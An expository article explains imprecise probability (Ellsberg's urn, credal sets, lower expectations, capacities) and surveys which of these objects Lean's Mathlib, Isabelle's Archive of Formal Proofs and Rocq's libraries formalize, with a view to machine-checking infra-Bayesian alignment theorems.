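# Imprecise probability in formal proof libraries: what is missing and what checking infra-Bayesian results would take

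## Sets of probabilities and machine-checked proofs

Imprecise probability represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions, or by lower and upper bounds on expected values, whereas ordinary probability theory uses a single distribution. Statisticians, engineers, economists and philosophers use it when the evidence is too thin or conflicting to pick out one distribution. Proof assistants are programs that check mathematical proofs step by step. The best known are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). Their users pool definitions and theorems in large shared libraries, and most of the probability theory in those libraries is the ordinary kind. In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, some theorists prove theorems about agents whose beliefs are sets of distributions. Checking those theorems by machine requires expressing the relevant parts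 of imprecise probability in a proof assistant.

### Ellsberg's urn

Introductions to imprecise probability usually start with an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* in 1961. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, in a proportion the player doesn't know. One ball is drawn at random. Ellsberg asked people whether they would rather bet on red or on black to win $100, and then whether they would rather bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow" for the same prize. A very common response was to choose red first and then "black or yellow".

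No probability distribution fits that pair of preferences. For someone who maximizes expected value, preferring red to black means giving red the higher probability. Preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow means that the probabilities of black and yellow add up to more than those of red and yellow. Subtracting yellow's probability from both sums leaves black with the higher probability, which contradicts the first preference. The statistician Leonard Savage had made that cancellation an axiom, the sure-thing principle. Under this axiom, if two options pay the same in some event, the size of that payment shouldn't affect the choice between them.

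Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by questioning people outside any controlled experiment. Some of them, including Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms, but others, including Savage himself, still wanted to violate them after thinking it over. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), later experiments found the pattern robust, though a few suggest it is rarer than people tend to assume.

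If black has probability *t*, the distributions over red, black and yellow that fit what the player knows are (1/3, *t*, 2/3 − *t*), with *t* anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it. It is 0 for black, because the urn has no black balls when *t* = 0, and 0 for yellow, because the urn has no yellow balls when *t* = 2/3. Black-or-yellow has probability *t* + (2/3 − *t*) = 2/3 whatever *t* is, so its lower probability is 2/3. With ordinary probabilities, if two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. Here the lower probabilities of black and yellow sum to 0, which is less than 2/3, because no single urn lacks both colours. The upper probability of an event is the largest probability in the set. It is 2/3 for black, for yellow and for black-or-yellow,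 so the upper probabilities of black and yellow sum to 4/3, which is more than 2/3.

### Gambles, credal sets and the maximin rule

A *gamble* is a bounded real-valued function on the possible states, read as an uncertain payoff. Take the gamble that pays 3 on red, 6 on black and 0 on yellow. Its expected value is 3 × 1/3 + 6*t* + 0 × (2/3 − *t*) = 1 + 6*t*, which runs from 1 to 5 as *t* runs from 0 to 2/3. So its *lower expectation* is 1 and its upper expectation is 5. For a set *C* of distributions over finitely many states and a gamble *f*, the general formula is

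$$\underline{E}(f) = \min_{p \in C} \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\, f(\omega).$$

The upper expectation of *f* uses a maximum instead of the minimum. It also equals minus the lower expectation of −*f*, so one functional is enough to define both. The lower probability of an event is the lower expectation of the gamble that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

A *credal set* is a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions. A closed set contains its limit points, so with finitely many states some distribution in it reaches the minimum expected value. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. Taken literally, the urn doesn't give a convex set, because dividing 60 balls between two colours allows only 61 values of *t*, from 0/90 to 60/90. Filling the gaps between these values changes no lower expectation, because expected value is linear in the distribution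 and so reaches its minimum at an extreme point of the set, here one of the two ends. Authors differ on whether to require closure and convexity. Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, requires only that a credal set be nonempty, and warns that sets which aren't closed or convex can matter for decision rules.

Under the *maximin rule*, an agent chooses the option whose lower expectation is highest. The rule applies to Ellsberg's four bets as follows, with payoffs in dollars.

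| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The rule picks red over black and black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow, which are the popular answers. A rule that compares only the worst payoffs would leave the player indifferent, as Ellsberg noted, because every bet in the table pays 0 at worst. The credal set keeps the one useful fact the player has, that a third of the balls are red.

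A defender of ordinary probability can reply that the player should also be uncertain about *t*, spread probability over its possible values, and average. An even spread gives 1/3 to each colour. The 3-6-0 gamble is then worth exactly 3, and the player has no reason to prefer either bet in either pair. Ellsberg was willing to grant that people can always form such an average, but he argued that it doesn't show what evidence it is based on. The same probabilities would describe an urn in which the player had counted 30 balls of each colour. Philosophers and economists still dispute whether it is rational to act on that difference in evidence. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, trace the pattern to a habit of suspecting that whoever offers a bet can influence the odds, and a model with ordinary probabilities can reproduce that. The dispute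 is about who should use credal sets and doesn't affect whether the theorems about them are true.

### Where the theory comes from

The philosopher Isaac Levi gave credal sets their name. A second line of work began with betting. Bruno de Finetti had treated a person's probability as a fair price, at which the person would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet. Cedric Smith in 1961 and Peter Williams in 1975 allowed the buying and selling prices to differ, and Peter Walley built a full theory on that idea in a 1991 book. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* explains the theory's central object, the *lower prevision*, which gives the highest price a person would pay for each gamble, subject to a few consistency axioms. Someone with the urn's credal set would pay up to 1 for the 3-6-0 gamble, would sell it for 5 or more, and would not commit to either at prices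 in between. The envelope theorem, stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, connects the two lines of work by showing that lower previsions that satisfy the axioms are the same thing as lower expectations over credal sets.

Economists derived the maximin rule from preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, began with another of Ellsberg's urn examples and asked which preferences amount to maximizing a lower expectation. They proved that five axioms are necessary and sufficient, and that the credal set is unique unless the agent is indifferent among all options. Three of the axioms are common. The fourth, certainty-independence, weakens the classical independence axiom by requiring only that mixing two options with the same constant payoff never reverses the preference between them. Under the fifth, uncertainty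 aversion, an agent indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as well as either one.

The urn shows why mixing can help. The 3-6-0 gamble and its mirror image, which pays 3 on red, 0 on black and 6 on yellow, each have a lower expectation of 1. Half of one plus half of the other pays 3 on every colour, so the mixture has a lower expectation of 3 because the two gambles hedge each other. An ordinary expectation of the mixture would equal the average of the two gambles' expectations.

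The same arithmetic turns up in more practical settings. Quaeghebeur teaches it with the example of a cheap blood test that can't tell group A from group B. In a sample of eight people, five test as "A or B", one as AB and two as O, so group A could make up anywhere from none to 5/8 of the population. One treatment works at rates of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1 for groups A, B, AB and O, and the other at 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. Both have an expected effectiveness between 0.425 and 0.4875, so they tie under the maximin rule. A coin flip between them ranks higher, because the first treatment does worst when everyone in doubt is A and the second when everyone is B. The coin flip's expected effectiveness is about 0.456 whatever the split between A and B.

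### What a kernel checks and what a library supplies

To have Lean or Rocq certify that the lower expectation of the 3-6-0 gamble is 1, a user writes the definitions and the claim in a formal language. The claim becomes a *type*, roughly a specification for an expression, and a proof is an expression that meets it. Users rarely write that expression by hand and instead call tactics, programs that simplify formulas or search for the next step, to assemble it. The *kernel*, a small program at the centre of the system, then checks the finished expression against the type, so a bug in a tactic can't make a correct kernel accept a false theorem. Rocq's manual traces this design to the de Bruijn criterion, that the part of the system users must trust should be small.

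Outsiders and AI systems now submit proofs that nobody has read, and these need more careful checking. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with possibly malicious ones and recommends a tool called comparator for them. Comparator starts from a trusted file that contains the theorem's statement. It checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, with the same underlying definitions, and uses only permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, it also runs the proof through several independently written kernels.

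None of this checks whether the formal statement means what the user intended. Lean's main library, for example, sets 1/0 equal to 0 so that division always returns a number. Suppose a user defines the probability of A given B as the probability of both divided by the probability of B. Then under any distribution that gives black probability 0, the probability of black given black is also 0. The urn's credal set contains such a distribution, so the lower probability of black given black is 0, and the kernel would accept a proof of it. The proof would be correct, and only a reader can notice that the definition is wrong for the purpose.

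A *proof library* saves users from starting with bare logic. Lean's library, Mathlib, had more than 270,000 theorems in 2.2 million lines in May 2026, according to Leo de Moura's *Lean* (2026). A proof about the urn can use Mathlib's real numbers, finite sums, convex sets, and the theorem that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of real vectors reaches its minimum. The proof's author can then use these to define credal sets and lower expectations.

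A theorem missing from a library does limited damage, because anyone can state it and try to prove it, and the kernel checks the proof. Missing lemmas can still hold up work. *MathlibLemma* (2026) describes proofs that have all their ideas in place but stall because the library lacks some small "obvious" fact. The paper's remedy is to find and formalize missing lemmas in bulk before anyone needs them, which is feasible because each proof can be checked automatically.

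A missing definition is a more serious gap, because nobody can state the theorems that use it, and no program can certify that a proposed definition is the right one. Gusakov, Nelson and Watt (2025), in *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries*, call structuring definitions the hardest part of formalizing a theory. People write a definition, prove standard theorems with it, and revise it where it proves awkward. One of their examples is the matroid, an abstract version of linear independence. Mathlib keeps a matroid's elements as a set inside a larger fixed type. The natural first attempt is to make the elements a type of their own, but matroid theorists delete elements all the time, and each deletion would produce a new type that the user must translate back to the old one. Matroids also have several equivalent descriptions, and Mathlib's definition includes two of them. Imprecise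 probability raises the same question of which descriptions to include, since a credal set and a lower prevision can describe the same beliefs.

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how the work of stating theorems compares with the work of proving them. The team went through 207 papers and judged how hard it would be to state each main theorem in Lean. Mathlib already had all the necessary definitions for only 40 of the papers. The team stated the main theorems of 50 papers by hand, adding definitions where they had to. The statements went up on a public benchmark on 17 August 2026, and by 2 October outside teams using AI had proved 40 of the 50. That rate doesn't predict results for the other 157 papers, because the team had started with the theorems that were easiest to state, and most of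 the others need definitions that Mathlib lacks. Even so, the proofs took less than seven weeks, compared with ten months for the statements. An AI audit also found mistakes in the formalizations of 11 papers, after the team had reviewed all 50 by hand.

Kevin Buzzard, who leads that project, had hoped that a few missing definitions would recur often enough to be obvious targets. Buzzard (2026) counted fewer than 1,000 missing definitions across about 250 recent papers, and none came up as many as 20 times. A definition that few people need can go unwritten for a long time.

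Alignment theorists need credal sets because of a weakness in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian agent spreads its belief over a class of hypotheses, each a complete probabilistic description of its environment. The standard guarantees that it will learn to act well assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is one of those hypotheses. An agent that is part of the world can't count on this, because the world contains its own hardware, other agents just as complicated, and much else that it lacks the computation to simulate. If the true environment is outside the class, the guarantees no longer apply. Uncertainty that no numerical probability captures is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921, though he thought that a player ignorant of an urn's contents would have to bet as if the chances were equal. With a credal set,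 a hypothesis can be incomplete and still be true. "A third of the balls are red" is true of Ellsberg's urn for every split of the other 60, even if somebody resets the split before each draw by a process the agent could never simulate. The expected payoff of each draw is still at least the lower expectation. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for alignment, builds on this idea. It weakens realizability to the requirement that at least one of the agent's incomplete hypotheses be true in what it does specify. If an agent is sure that there are 30 red balls when there are only 20, the lower expectation no longer guarantees a minimum expected payoff.

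## Finding out what is already formalized

Someone who wants to machine-check an infra-Bayesian theorem first has to find out which of the definitions it needs already exist in a proof library. It's easy to get this wrong. In *Is there a library for Probability Theory?*, a post on the Lean community's chat forum, Zhang (2025) said that Mathlib didn't seem to cover the subject. Another user replied within the hour with a link to Mathlib's section on probability. A search can also miss a single definition if the library uses an unfamiliar name for it.

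Four objects are worth looking for besides credal sets and lower previsions. A *capacity* is a function on events that is 0 on the empty event and 1 on the certain one, and never falls when an event grows, but it need not be additive. A *belief function* is a capacity defined by giving sets of states nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Its value on an event is the total weight of the sets inside that event. The lower probability for Ellsberg's urn is a belief function with weight 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}. The *Choquet integral* extends a capacity from events to gambles, as the ordinary integral does for a probability. An *infradistribution*, the infra-Bayesian counterpart of a belief, is a set of scaled probability measures, each paired with a constant, that meets certain closure conditions.

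### Searching by name, by form and by field

Searching by name is quick but unreliable. A web search for lower previsions finds *Lower Probabilities*, the manual for improb, a Python package that calculates with lower previsions but contains no formal proofs. Searches for "capacity" and "Choquet" lead to formal proofs in Lean, but they concern a different kind of capacity.

Searching by the form of a statement avoids the naming problem. The patterns to look for are a convex set of probability measures and an infimum, over a set of measures, of the integral of one fixed function. A lower expectation is also a superlinear functional: the value of a sum is at least the sum of the values, and multiplying a gamble by a positive constant multiplies its value by the same constant. Lean users can search for these patterns with Loogle, which matches the shape of a statement, or Moogle, which takes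 queries in plain English. Suprema and sublinear functionals are also worth searching for, because an author who works with upper expectations will use those instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the infimum a lower envelope, so that name is worth trying too.

Other fields use the same objects under different names. In finance, a coherent risk measure is a lower expectation with the sign reversed, so the 3-6-0 gamble on Ellsberg's urn has a risk of −1. A formal finance library has a theorem about such measures. In cooperative game theory, a function assigns each coalition of players the amount it can secure for itself. If larger coalitions never secure less, that function is a capacity, up to scaling. Game theorists use the name "core" for the set of distributions that give every event at least its capacity. Bel-Games, a Rocq project, treats belief functions as part of a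 theory of games. Computer scientists who study programs that flip coins and also leave some choices open describe the possible results by a convex set of distributions. They call the collection of such sets a convex powerdomain, but the mathematics wiki nLab lists a "convex powerset of distributions monad" in its index *Category — probability*.

Small packages outside the main libraries need a separate search. For example, formalproofs' *Basic Probability Formalization in Lean* contains a proof that dynamic programming can compute optimal policies, which a search of Mathlib would not find. Lean projects also often host copies of Mathlib's documentation, built from whichever version they use, and web searches return these copies along with the official site. One copy of Mathlib's *Operations on outer measures* marks several names as deprecated since 23 June 2026, so it can't describe an earlier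 version, but other copies have no such date to check.

### Ordinary probability in the three main libraries

Mathlib, Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs and Rocq's MathComp-Analysis all have sigma-algebras (collections of events that a measure can assign a size to), measures, measurable functions and the Lebesgue integral. They differ in what their contributors have built on these foundations.

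Mathlib's probability section relies heavily on *Markov kernels*. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) explains them with a weather example. The chance of a good day tomorrow is 0.8 if today is good and 0.4 if today is bad. A kernel assigns a distribution to each starting point in this way, and it must also satisfy a measurability condition, which holds automatically in small examples like this one. Mathlib can chain kernels, run them side by side, or combine one with a starting distribution to get a joint distribution. If today is good with probability 1/2, the joint distribution gives probability 0.4 to two good days and 0.1 to a good day followed by a bad one.

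The disintegration theorem goes in the opposite direction, from a joint distribution back to a kernel. Here division is enough, since 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. The theorem is needed when the observed quantity is continuous, because each exact value then has probability zero and the division is undefined. Mathlib's *Existence of disintegration of measures and kernels for standard Borel spaces* covers outcomes in any *standard Borel* space, which includes the real line and every countable set. Mathlib defines conditional distributions and Bayesian posteriors from this theorem, as Degenne describes. The kernels, their properties and disintegration take up about 10,000 lines.

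Theorems about an agent that acts repeatedly also need distributions over infinite sequences. Mathlib has the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which combines countably many kernels into a single distribution. The Kolmogorov extension theorem handles processes in continuous time. Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues (2025) proved it in *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean*, in a separate repository, and were still moving their code into Mathlib in December 2025.

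The Archive of Formal Proofs has 1,024 separately authored entries and about 325,400 lemmas, according to its *Statistics* page. An auditor can start with the index *Mathematics/Probability theory*, which includes verified algorithms for Markov decision processes, but relevant entries from other fields may be listed elsewhere. Hirata (2025), in *Formalized Foundations for Higher-Order Probability Theory*, describes entries on standard Borel spaces, disintegration, a metric on the space of finite measures, and Prokhorov's theorem, which gives conditions for a set of measures to be relatively compact. With infinitely many states, a result of this kind is needed to show that some distribution in a credal set attains the lower expectation. When Hirata compared Isabelle's libraries with Mathlib in early 2025, Mathlib had the metric but not Prokhorov's theorem. Hirata also proved the Riesz representation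 theorem, which takes about nine pages in Walter Rudin's textbook and more than 2,100 lines in Isabelle.

Related-work sections help with an audit, but they can mislead. Degenne cites an Isabelle paper and a Rocq paper on kernels and correctly notes that neither discusses disintegration. Hirata's entry on disintegration has been in Isabelle's Archive since 2023, but a reader could easily conclude from Degenne's remark that Isabelle lacks the theorem.

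Rocq's package index lists measure theory, integration and probability among the keywords for the 16 March 2026 release of MathComp-Analysis. The library's tutorial, *karate rocq*, covers sigma-algebras, measures, measurable functions and integration. Rocq also has kernels, including the sigma-finite ones, which Degenne left out of Mathlib until someone needs them. A separate Rocq library, *FormalML*, has general conditional expectation, which its developers used to prove a convergence theorem for stochastic processes.

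### Where the imprecise objects are

The table is current as of early December 2026. "None found" means that searches by name, form and field found no general definition.

| Object | Mathlib, Archive of Formal Proofs, MathComp-Analysis | Separate projects | Setting covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credal set | None found | Convex powerdomains, in program semantics | Distributions with finite support |
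| Lower prevision | None found | Coherent risk measures, in a finance library | Finite |
| Capacity | None found | Bel-Games | Finite |
| Choquet integral | None found | Bel-Games | Finite |
| Belief function | None found | Bel-Games | Finite |
| Infradistribution | None found | None found | None |

The separate projects don't form a single library. They have different purposes and use different definitions, and a proof in Lean can't simply import a theorem from Rocq. None of them covers general distributions over infinitely many states, which infra-Bayesian theory needs for its infinite histories.

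### The Choquet capacities in Lean

Two Lean projects define something called a Choquet capacity, and neither appears in the table. BrownianMotion's *Choquet capacity* defines it as a monotone function from sets to the numbers from 0 to infinity that meets two continuity conditions. The capacity of the union of a growing sequence of sets must equal the limit of their capacities, and the same must hold for the intersection of a shrinking sequence if its sets belong to some chosen family. zetesis-puremath's *Choquet capacity* has the same conditions, with the closed sets as the family.

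These conditions are used to prove that certain sets are measurable. If *S* is a measurable set of pairs (*x*, *y*), then its *projection*, the set of every *x* that has at least one partner *y* in *S*, may not be measurable. Projections are hard to avoid in the study of random paths. For example, the set of outcomes for which a path enters some region before noon is the projection of the set of pairs of an outcome and a time before noon at which the path is in the region. Without a way to handle projections, the event that the path enters the region before noon might have no probability.

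*Choquet's Capacitability Theorem and Measurable Projection* (2019) explains how to extend a probability measure to certain sets that may not be events. The outer probability of a set *A* is the smallest probability of any event that contains *A*, and its inner probability is the largest probability of any event inside *A*. If the two are equal, *A* differs from an event only by a negligible set, and the measure extends to it. Outer probability isn't additive, but it is a Choquet capacity. Choquet's capacitability theorem therefore gives an event inside *A* with the same outer probability as *A*, so the inner and outer probabilities of *A* are equal.

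BrownianMotion proves the capacitability theorem and derives from it that projections of measurable sets are measurable for every finite measure, if the *y*s come from a standard Borel space. The other project proves a version for *analytic* sets, which are continuous images of the space of infinite sequences of natural numbers: the capacity of such a set is the supremum of the capacities of the compact sets inside it. ZPM's *Choquet capacitability for analytic sets* outlines the proof. One chooses a bound on the first term of the sequences, then on the second, and so on. Because capacity is continuous along growing sets, a large enough bound loses as little capacity as one likes at each step. The sequences that obey all the bounds have a compact image, and continuity along shrinking closed sets shows that the estimate also holds for this image.

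With a finite number of states, as in the urn, the continuity conditions add nothing, because every growing or shrinking sequence of events eventually stops changing. With infinitely many states, they rule out some of the simplest lower probabilities. Suppose someone knows only that a quantity is a natural number. The credal set contains every distribution on the natural numbers. The event "at most *n*" has lower probability 0 for every *n*, because some distribution in the set puts all its probability on *n* + 1. The union of these events is certain, so its lower probability is 1, while the limit of their lower probabilities is 0. This lower probability is a capacity in the ordinary sense but not by either Lean definition. Neither project defines a Choquet integral.

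The confusion may also arise in Mathlib. FLT_Proofs' *Choquet Capacity Theory*, part of a learning theory project, has the same compact-capacity definitions and describes itself as a candidate for contribution to Mathlib. Mathlib could use more results of this type, since the to-do list in its *Bayes estimator* includes measurable selection theorems, which would let a statistician pick a best estimate for each possible observation while keeping the rule measurable. If the capacity code is added, searching Mathlib for "Choquet" will return results, but the table's entry for capacities will still be correct.

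### Lower integrals, outer measures and minimax risk

The "lower" in Mathlib's *Lower Lebesgue integral for ℝ≥0∞-valued functions* refers to how the integral is built. It is the supremum of the integrals of the simple functions, those with finitely many values, that lie below the given function. Only one measure is involved. If all three colours have probability 1/3, the lower Lebesgue integral of the 3-6-0 gamble is 3, its ordinary expected value. Mathlib also has a theorem that the integral of the infimum of several functions is at most the infimum of their integrals. Both infima are taken over functions, with the measure fixed, whereas a lower expectation is an infimum over measures for a single function.

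The two agree in a special case. The simple functions have to be measurable, and a coarse enough sigma-algebra leaves very few of them. Suppose the only events, apart from the empty and certain ones, are "red", with probability 1/3, and "black or yellow", with probability 2/3. A measurable function must take the same value on black as on yellow, so the largest one below the 3-6-0 gamble is 3 on red and 0 elsewhere. Its integral is 1, which equals the urn's lower expectation. With finitely many states, choosing the sigma-algebra this way gives the lower expectation of any nonnegative gamble when the player's knowledge consists of exact probabilities for the blocks of a partition.

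The lower Lebesgue integral doesn't work for a second urn, in which the player knows only that red and black balls are equally numerous. The probabilities of red, black and yellow are then (*s*, *s*, 1 − 2*s*), with *s* between 0 and 1/2, and only the empty and certain events have exact probabilities. A gamble that pays 2 on red, 0 on black and 1 on yellow has an expected value of 1 for every *s*, but its lower Lebesgue integral, computed from those two events alone, is 0.

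Outer measures are also close to imprecise probabilities, but in a different way. Mathlib's *Definitions of an outer measure and the corresponding FunLike class* requires an outer measure to be 0 on the empty set, monotone and countably subadditive, which means the value of a countable union is never more than the sum of the values of its parts. Upper probabilities behave this way, but lower probabilities may not. In Ellsberg's urn, the lower probability of drawing black or yellow is greater than the lower probabilities of black and yellow added together, so the urn's lower probability can't be an outer measure.

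Mathlib can take the supremum or infimum of a set of outer measures. It takes the supremum separately for each set of states, so applying it to the urn's credal set gives exactly the upper probability. The infimum is "not simply the minimum value", according to the documentation. Mathlib's *Outer measures from functions* first defines an auxiliary function, sInfGen, that takes the infimum separately for each set, which on the urn gives exactly the lower probability. To get an outer measure, Mathlib then covers each set with smaller ones so that their sInfGen values have the smallest total, and it can use a different measure for each piece of the cover. Black has probability 0 if the urn has no black balls, and yellow has probability 0 if it has no yellow ones. These two pieces cover black-or-yellow and their values add up to 0, so the infimum gives black-or-yellow 0 instead of its lower probability,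 2/3.

Importing sInfGen on its own and calling it a lower probability would be correct for events, but values for events don't determine values for gambles. The urn with equal numbers of red and black balls gives every event the same lower and upper probabilities as an urn in which red and black each make up at most half of the balls. But a gamble that pays 2 on red, 0 on black and 1 on yellow has a lower expectation of 1 for the first urn and only 1/2 for the second, because the second might be half black and half yellow.

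The closest match in Mathlib is the *minimax risk* of an estimation problem, defined in *Risk of an estimator*. Each way of making the estimate has a worst-case expected loss over the parameter values, and the minimax risk is the infimum of these worst cases. For example, let the parameter be *t*, the unknown proportion of black balls in Ellsberg's urn, and let the "estimate" be a bet of the usual $100 on red or on black, made without data. Let the loss be $100 minus the expected payoff. Betting on red loses about $66.67 for every *t*, while betting on black loses 100 − 100*t*, which is $100 at worst. Mixing in any chance of betting on black makes the worst case worse, so the minimax risk is also about $66.67. This equals 100 minus the lower expectation of betting on red, the option that the maximin rule picks.

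So Mathlib can already express some maximin choices. But the minimax risk is one number for a whole decision problem, and Mathlib has no accompanying definition that assigns a lower expectation to every gamble. It also has few results about the minimax risk. *Basic properties of the risk of an estimator* proves that the minimax risk is at least the Bayes risk, the lowest average loss under a prior, for every prior. The minimax theorem, by which the two are equal for the worst prior in many cases, is still on the to-do list.

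### How much an empty search result shows

Showing that a library lacks a definition would take a reading of the whole library by someone who recognizes the idea in any form. A search can miss a definition because its author reversed a sign, because it is a helper inside another construction, as sInfGen is, or because the code is in an unmerged pull request. Search results can also go out of date within weeks. The "none found" entries for the three main libraries are still fairly strong evidence about what a newcomer could import, since searches using several fields' terms agree. They are weaker evidence about separate projects, where a single unindexed repository could change the answer. Asking the libraries' maintainers is an easy extra check, as Zhang's exchange showed.

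Accepting a false match is worse than overlooking an existing definition. Someone who overlooks a definition wastes time writing another, but can later prove the two equivalent. A false match leads to checked theorems about the wrong object. For example, if Mathlib's infimum of outer measures were used as the lower probability, one could prove in Lean that drawing a black or yellow ball has lower probability 0, even in an urn where 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow.

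## Why the libraries lack a general theory

There seems to be no public record of anyone proposing credal sets for Mathlib or of a maintainer rejecting them, so any explanation of the gap is partly an inference from how proof libraries grow in general. Library developers have documented some of the pressures well, such as the amount of work involved and the shortage of reviewers. Other explanations, such as a lack of people who know both fields, are plausible but have much less evidence.

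### What later theorems need

Libraries have usually grown because somebody needed a particular theorem. Paulson recalls in *Why not just use Lean?* that the group behind HOL, an older proof assistant, worked on verifying hardware. Checking floating-point circuits required real analysis, and John Harrison soon went on to prove the prime number theorem. Lean's library grew instead from mathematicians' interest in the sophisticated constructions of mainstream mathematics, such as schemes and perfectoid spaces. Rocq, then called Coq, had only the Riemann integral until a team that wanted to verify numerical analysis added the Lebesgue integral (*A Coq Formalization of Lebesgue Integration of Nonnegative Functions*, 2021).

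Mainstream probability rarely requires credal sets or capacities. Formalizing the law of large numbers, for example, involves only one measure at a time. Even much of decision theory can be done with ordinary probability. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalizes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Lean using Mathlib's existing measure theory and linear functionals. Under that theorem, preferences that satisfy a few axioms amount to maximizing an expected value. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem is the counterpart for the maximin rule, and stating it in Lean would first require defining a lower expectation.

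The exceptions fit this pattern. People in finance, game theory and program semantics built the finite pieces of imprecise probability that they needed. The BrownianMotion project defined Choquet capacities for its work on random paths, and that work doesn't need a Choquet integral.

Mathlib's guidance for contributors also favours established mathematics. In *How to contribute to mathlib*, the Lean community asks anyone with a new theory whether mathematics departments typically teach or study it, and whether it falls within the maintainers' own interests. Imprecise probability probably does badly on the first question, since much of the work on it happens in statistics, engineering, economics and philosophy, but this is a guess about how maintainers would apply the guide. Mathlib has no formal description of its scope, and the community invites people with doubtful cases to ask on the forum.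 Some computer science also fits poorly. In *CSLib*, Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) describe a separate Lean library for computer science and say that some of its basic definitions are not naturally in scope for Mathlib.

### An alignment theorem that people did formalize

Theorems about AI alignment can be formalized in Lean. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, an entry in Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, describes a Google DeepMind project from 2023. In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue against each other to convince a human judge. The original theory gave the debaters unlimited computing power and didn't allow for randomness. In a 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras limited the debaters' computing power and had them argue about the result of a randomized computation that can query an *oracle*, a source of random answers. If small changes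 in the oracle's probabilities have only a small effect on the result, an honest debater can bring the judge to the right answer with at least a stated probability. The DeepMind team proved this in Lean, counting only oracle queries as time and leaving out the paper's claims about memory.

The project needed only ordinary probability. It starts from a file that defines probability distributions with finite support, and these represent every random computation in it. The theorem does contain a worst case, because a dishonest debater may use any strategy, but a guarantee of this kind can be written as "for every strategy the dishonest debater might use, the judge is right with at least a certain probability." Each strategy leads to a single ordinary distribution, and nobody has to collect those distributions into a set. Ellsberg's urn can be treated the same way. "For every *t* from 0 to 2/3,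 the ball is black or yellow with probability 2/3" is a theorem about ordinary distributions, even though it also gives a lower probability.

This works when the worst case appears once, at the outside of the theorem, but not when the set of distributions is itself an object in the theorem. An infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses are such sets, and the agent has to update them on evidence, so the sets need their own definition and lemmas. Many alignment theorems about adversaries could probably avoid credal sets as the debate theorem does, but infra-Bayesian theorems can't in general.

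The debate project is also evidence that people who want a particular result will formalize it even when the library they need is missing. The DeepMind team had no complexity library to build on, so it wrote the few definitions it needed. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one systematic effort to formalize the complexity of algorithms in Lean. They describe it as focused on stochastic oracle computations, so it was probably the debate project.

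### Linear integrals and rival definitions

Another possible explanation is that the existing theory of integration assumes linearity throughout, so it is of little use for imprecise probability. Mathlib defines its main integral as a continuous linear map on simple functions and then extends that map to all integrable functions, as *A Coq Formalization of the Bochner integral* (2022) notes in comparing Lean's approach with its own. Later proofs rely on this linearity, constantly replacing the integral of a sum with a sum of integrals.

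The Choquet integral doesn't allow this step in general. *A Nonlinear Extension of Korovkin's Theorem* (2020) lists the main exception, *comonotonic* functions, which never move in opposite directions from one state to another. On Ellsberg's urn, the Choquet integral with respect to the lower probability equals the lower expectation. The 3-6-0 gamble and a gamble that pays 100 on black alone are comonotonic. Their lower expectations are 1 and 0, and the lower expectation of their sum is 1. The 3-6-0 gamble and its mirror image move in opposite directions between black and yellow. Their lower expectations add up to 2, but the lower expectation of their sum is 6, because together they pay 6 on every colour.

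Still, a lot of the existing theory carries over. A lower expectation is a minimum of ordinary expectations, so proofs about it can use linearity for one distribution at a time. Take the claim that the lower expectation of a sum is at least the sum of the lower expectations. For any distribution *p* in the credal set,

$$E_p(f+g) = E_p(f) + E_p(g) \ge \underline{E}(f) + \underline{E}(g).$$

Since this holds for every *p* in the set, it holds for the one that gives *f* + *g* its smallest expected value. The proof uses only one fact about integration, that ordinary expectations are linear. The Choquet integral is also built from familiar parts, since it is defined as a sum of two improper Riemann integrals. Handling infinitely many states would require proving new versions of the convergence theorems, which could be a lot of work. But expectations over finitely many states are finite sums,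 so nonlinearity can't explain why the libraries lack even the finite theory.

Rival definitions are a nuisance for a newcomer, who has to choose between credal sets and lower previsions, and then decide whether credal sets must be closed and convex. The two meanings of "capacity" cause more trouble, and even the full name, "Choquet capacity", is ambiguous. *Hierarchical Structure of Uncertainty* (2023) uses the term for the broader notion from decision theory, without the continuity conditions in the Lean definitions.

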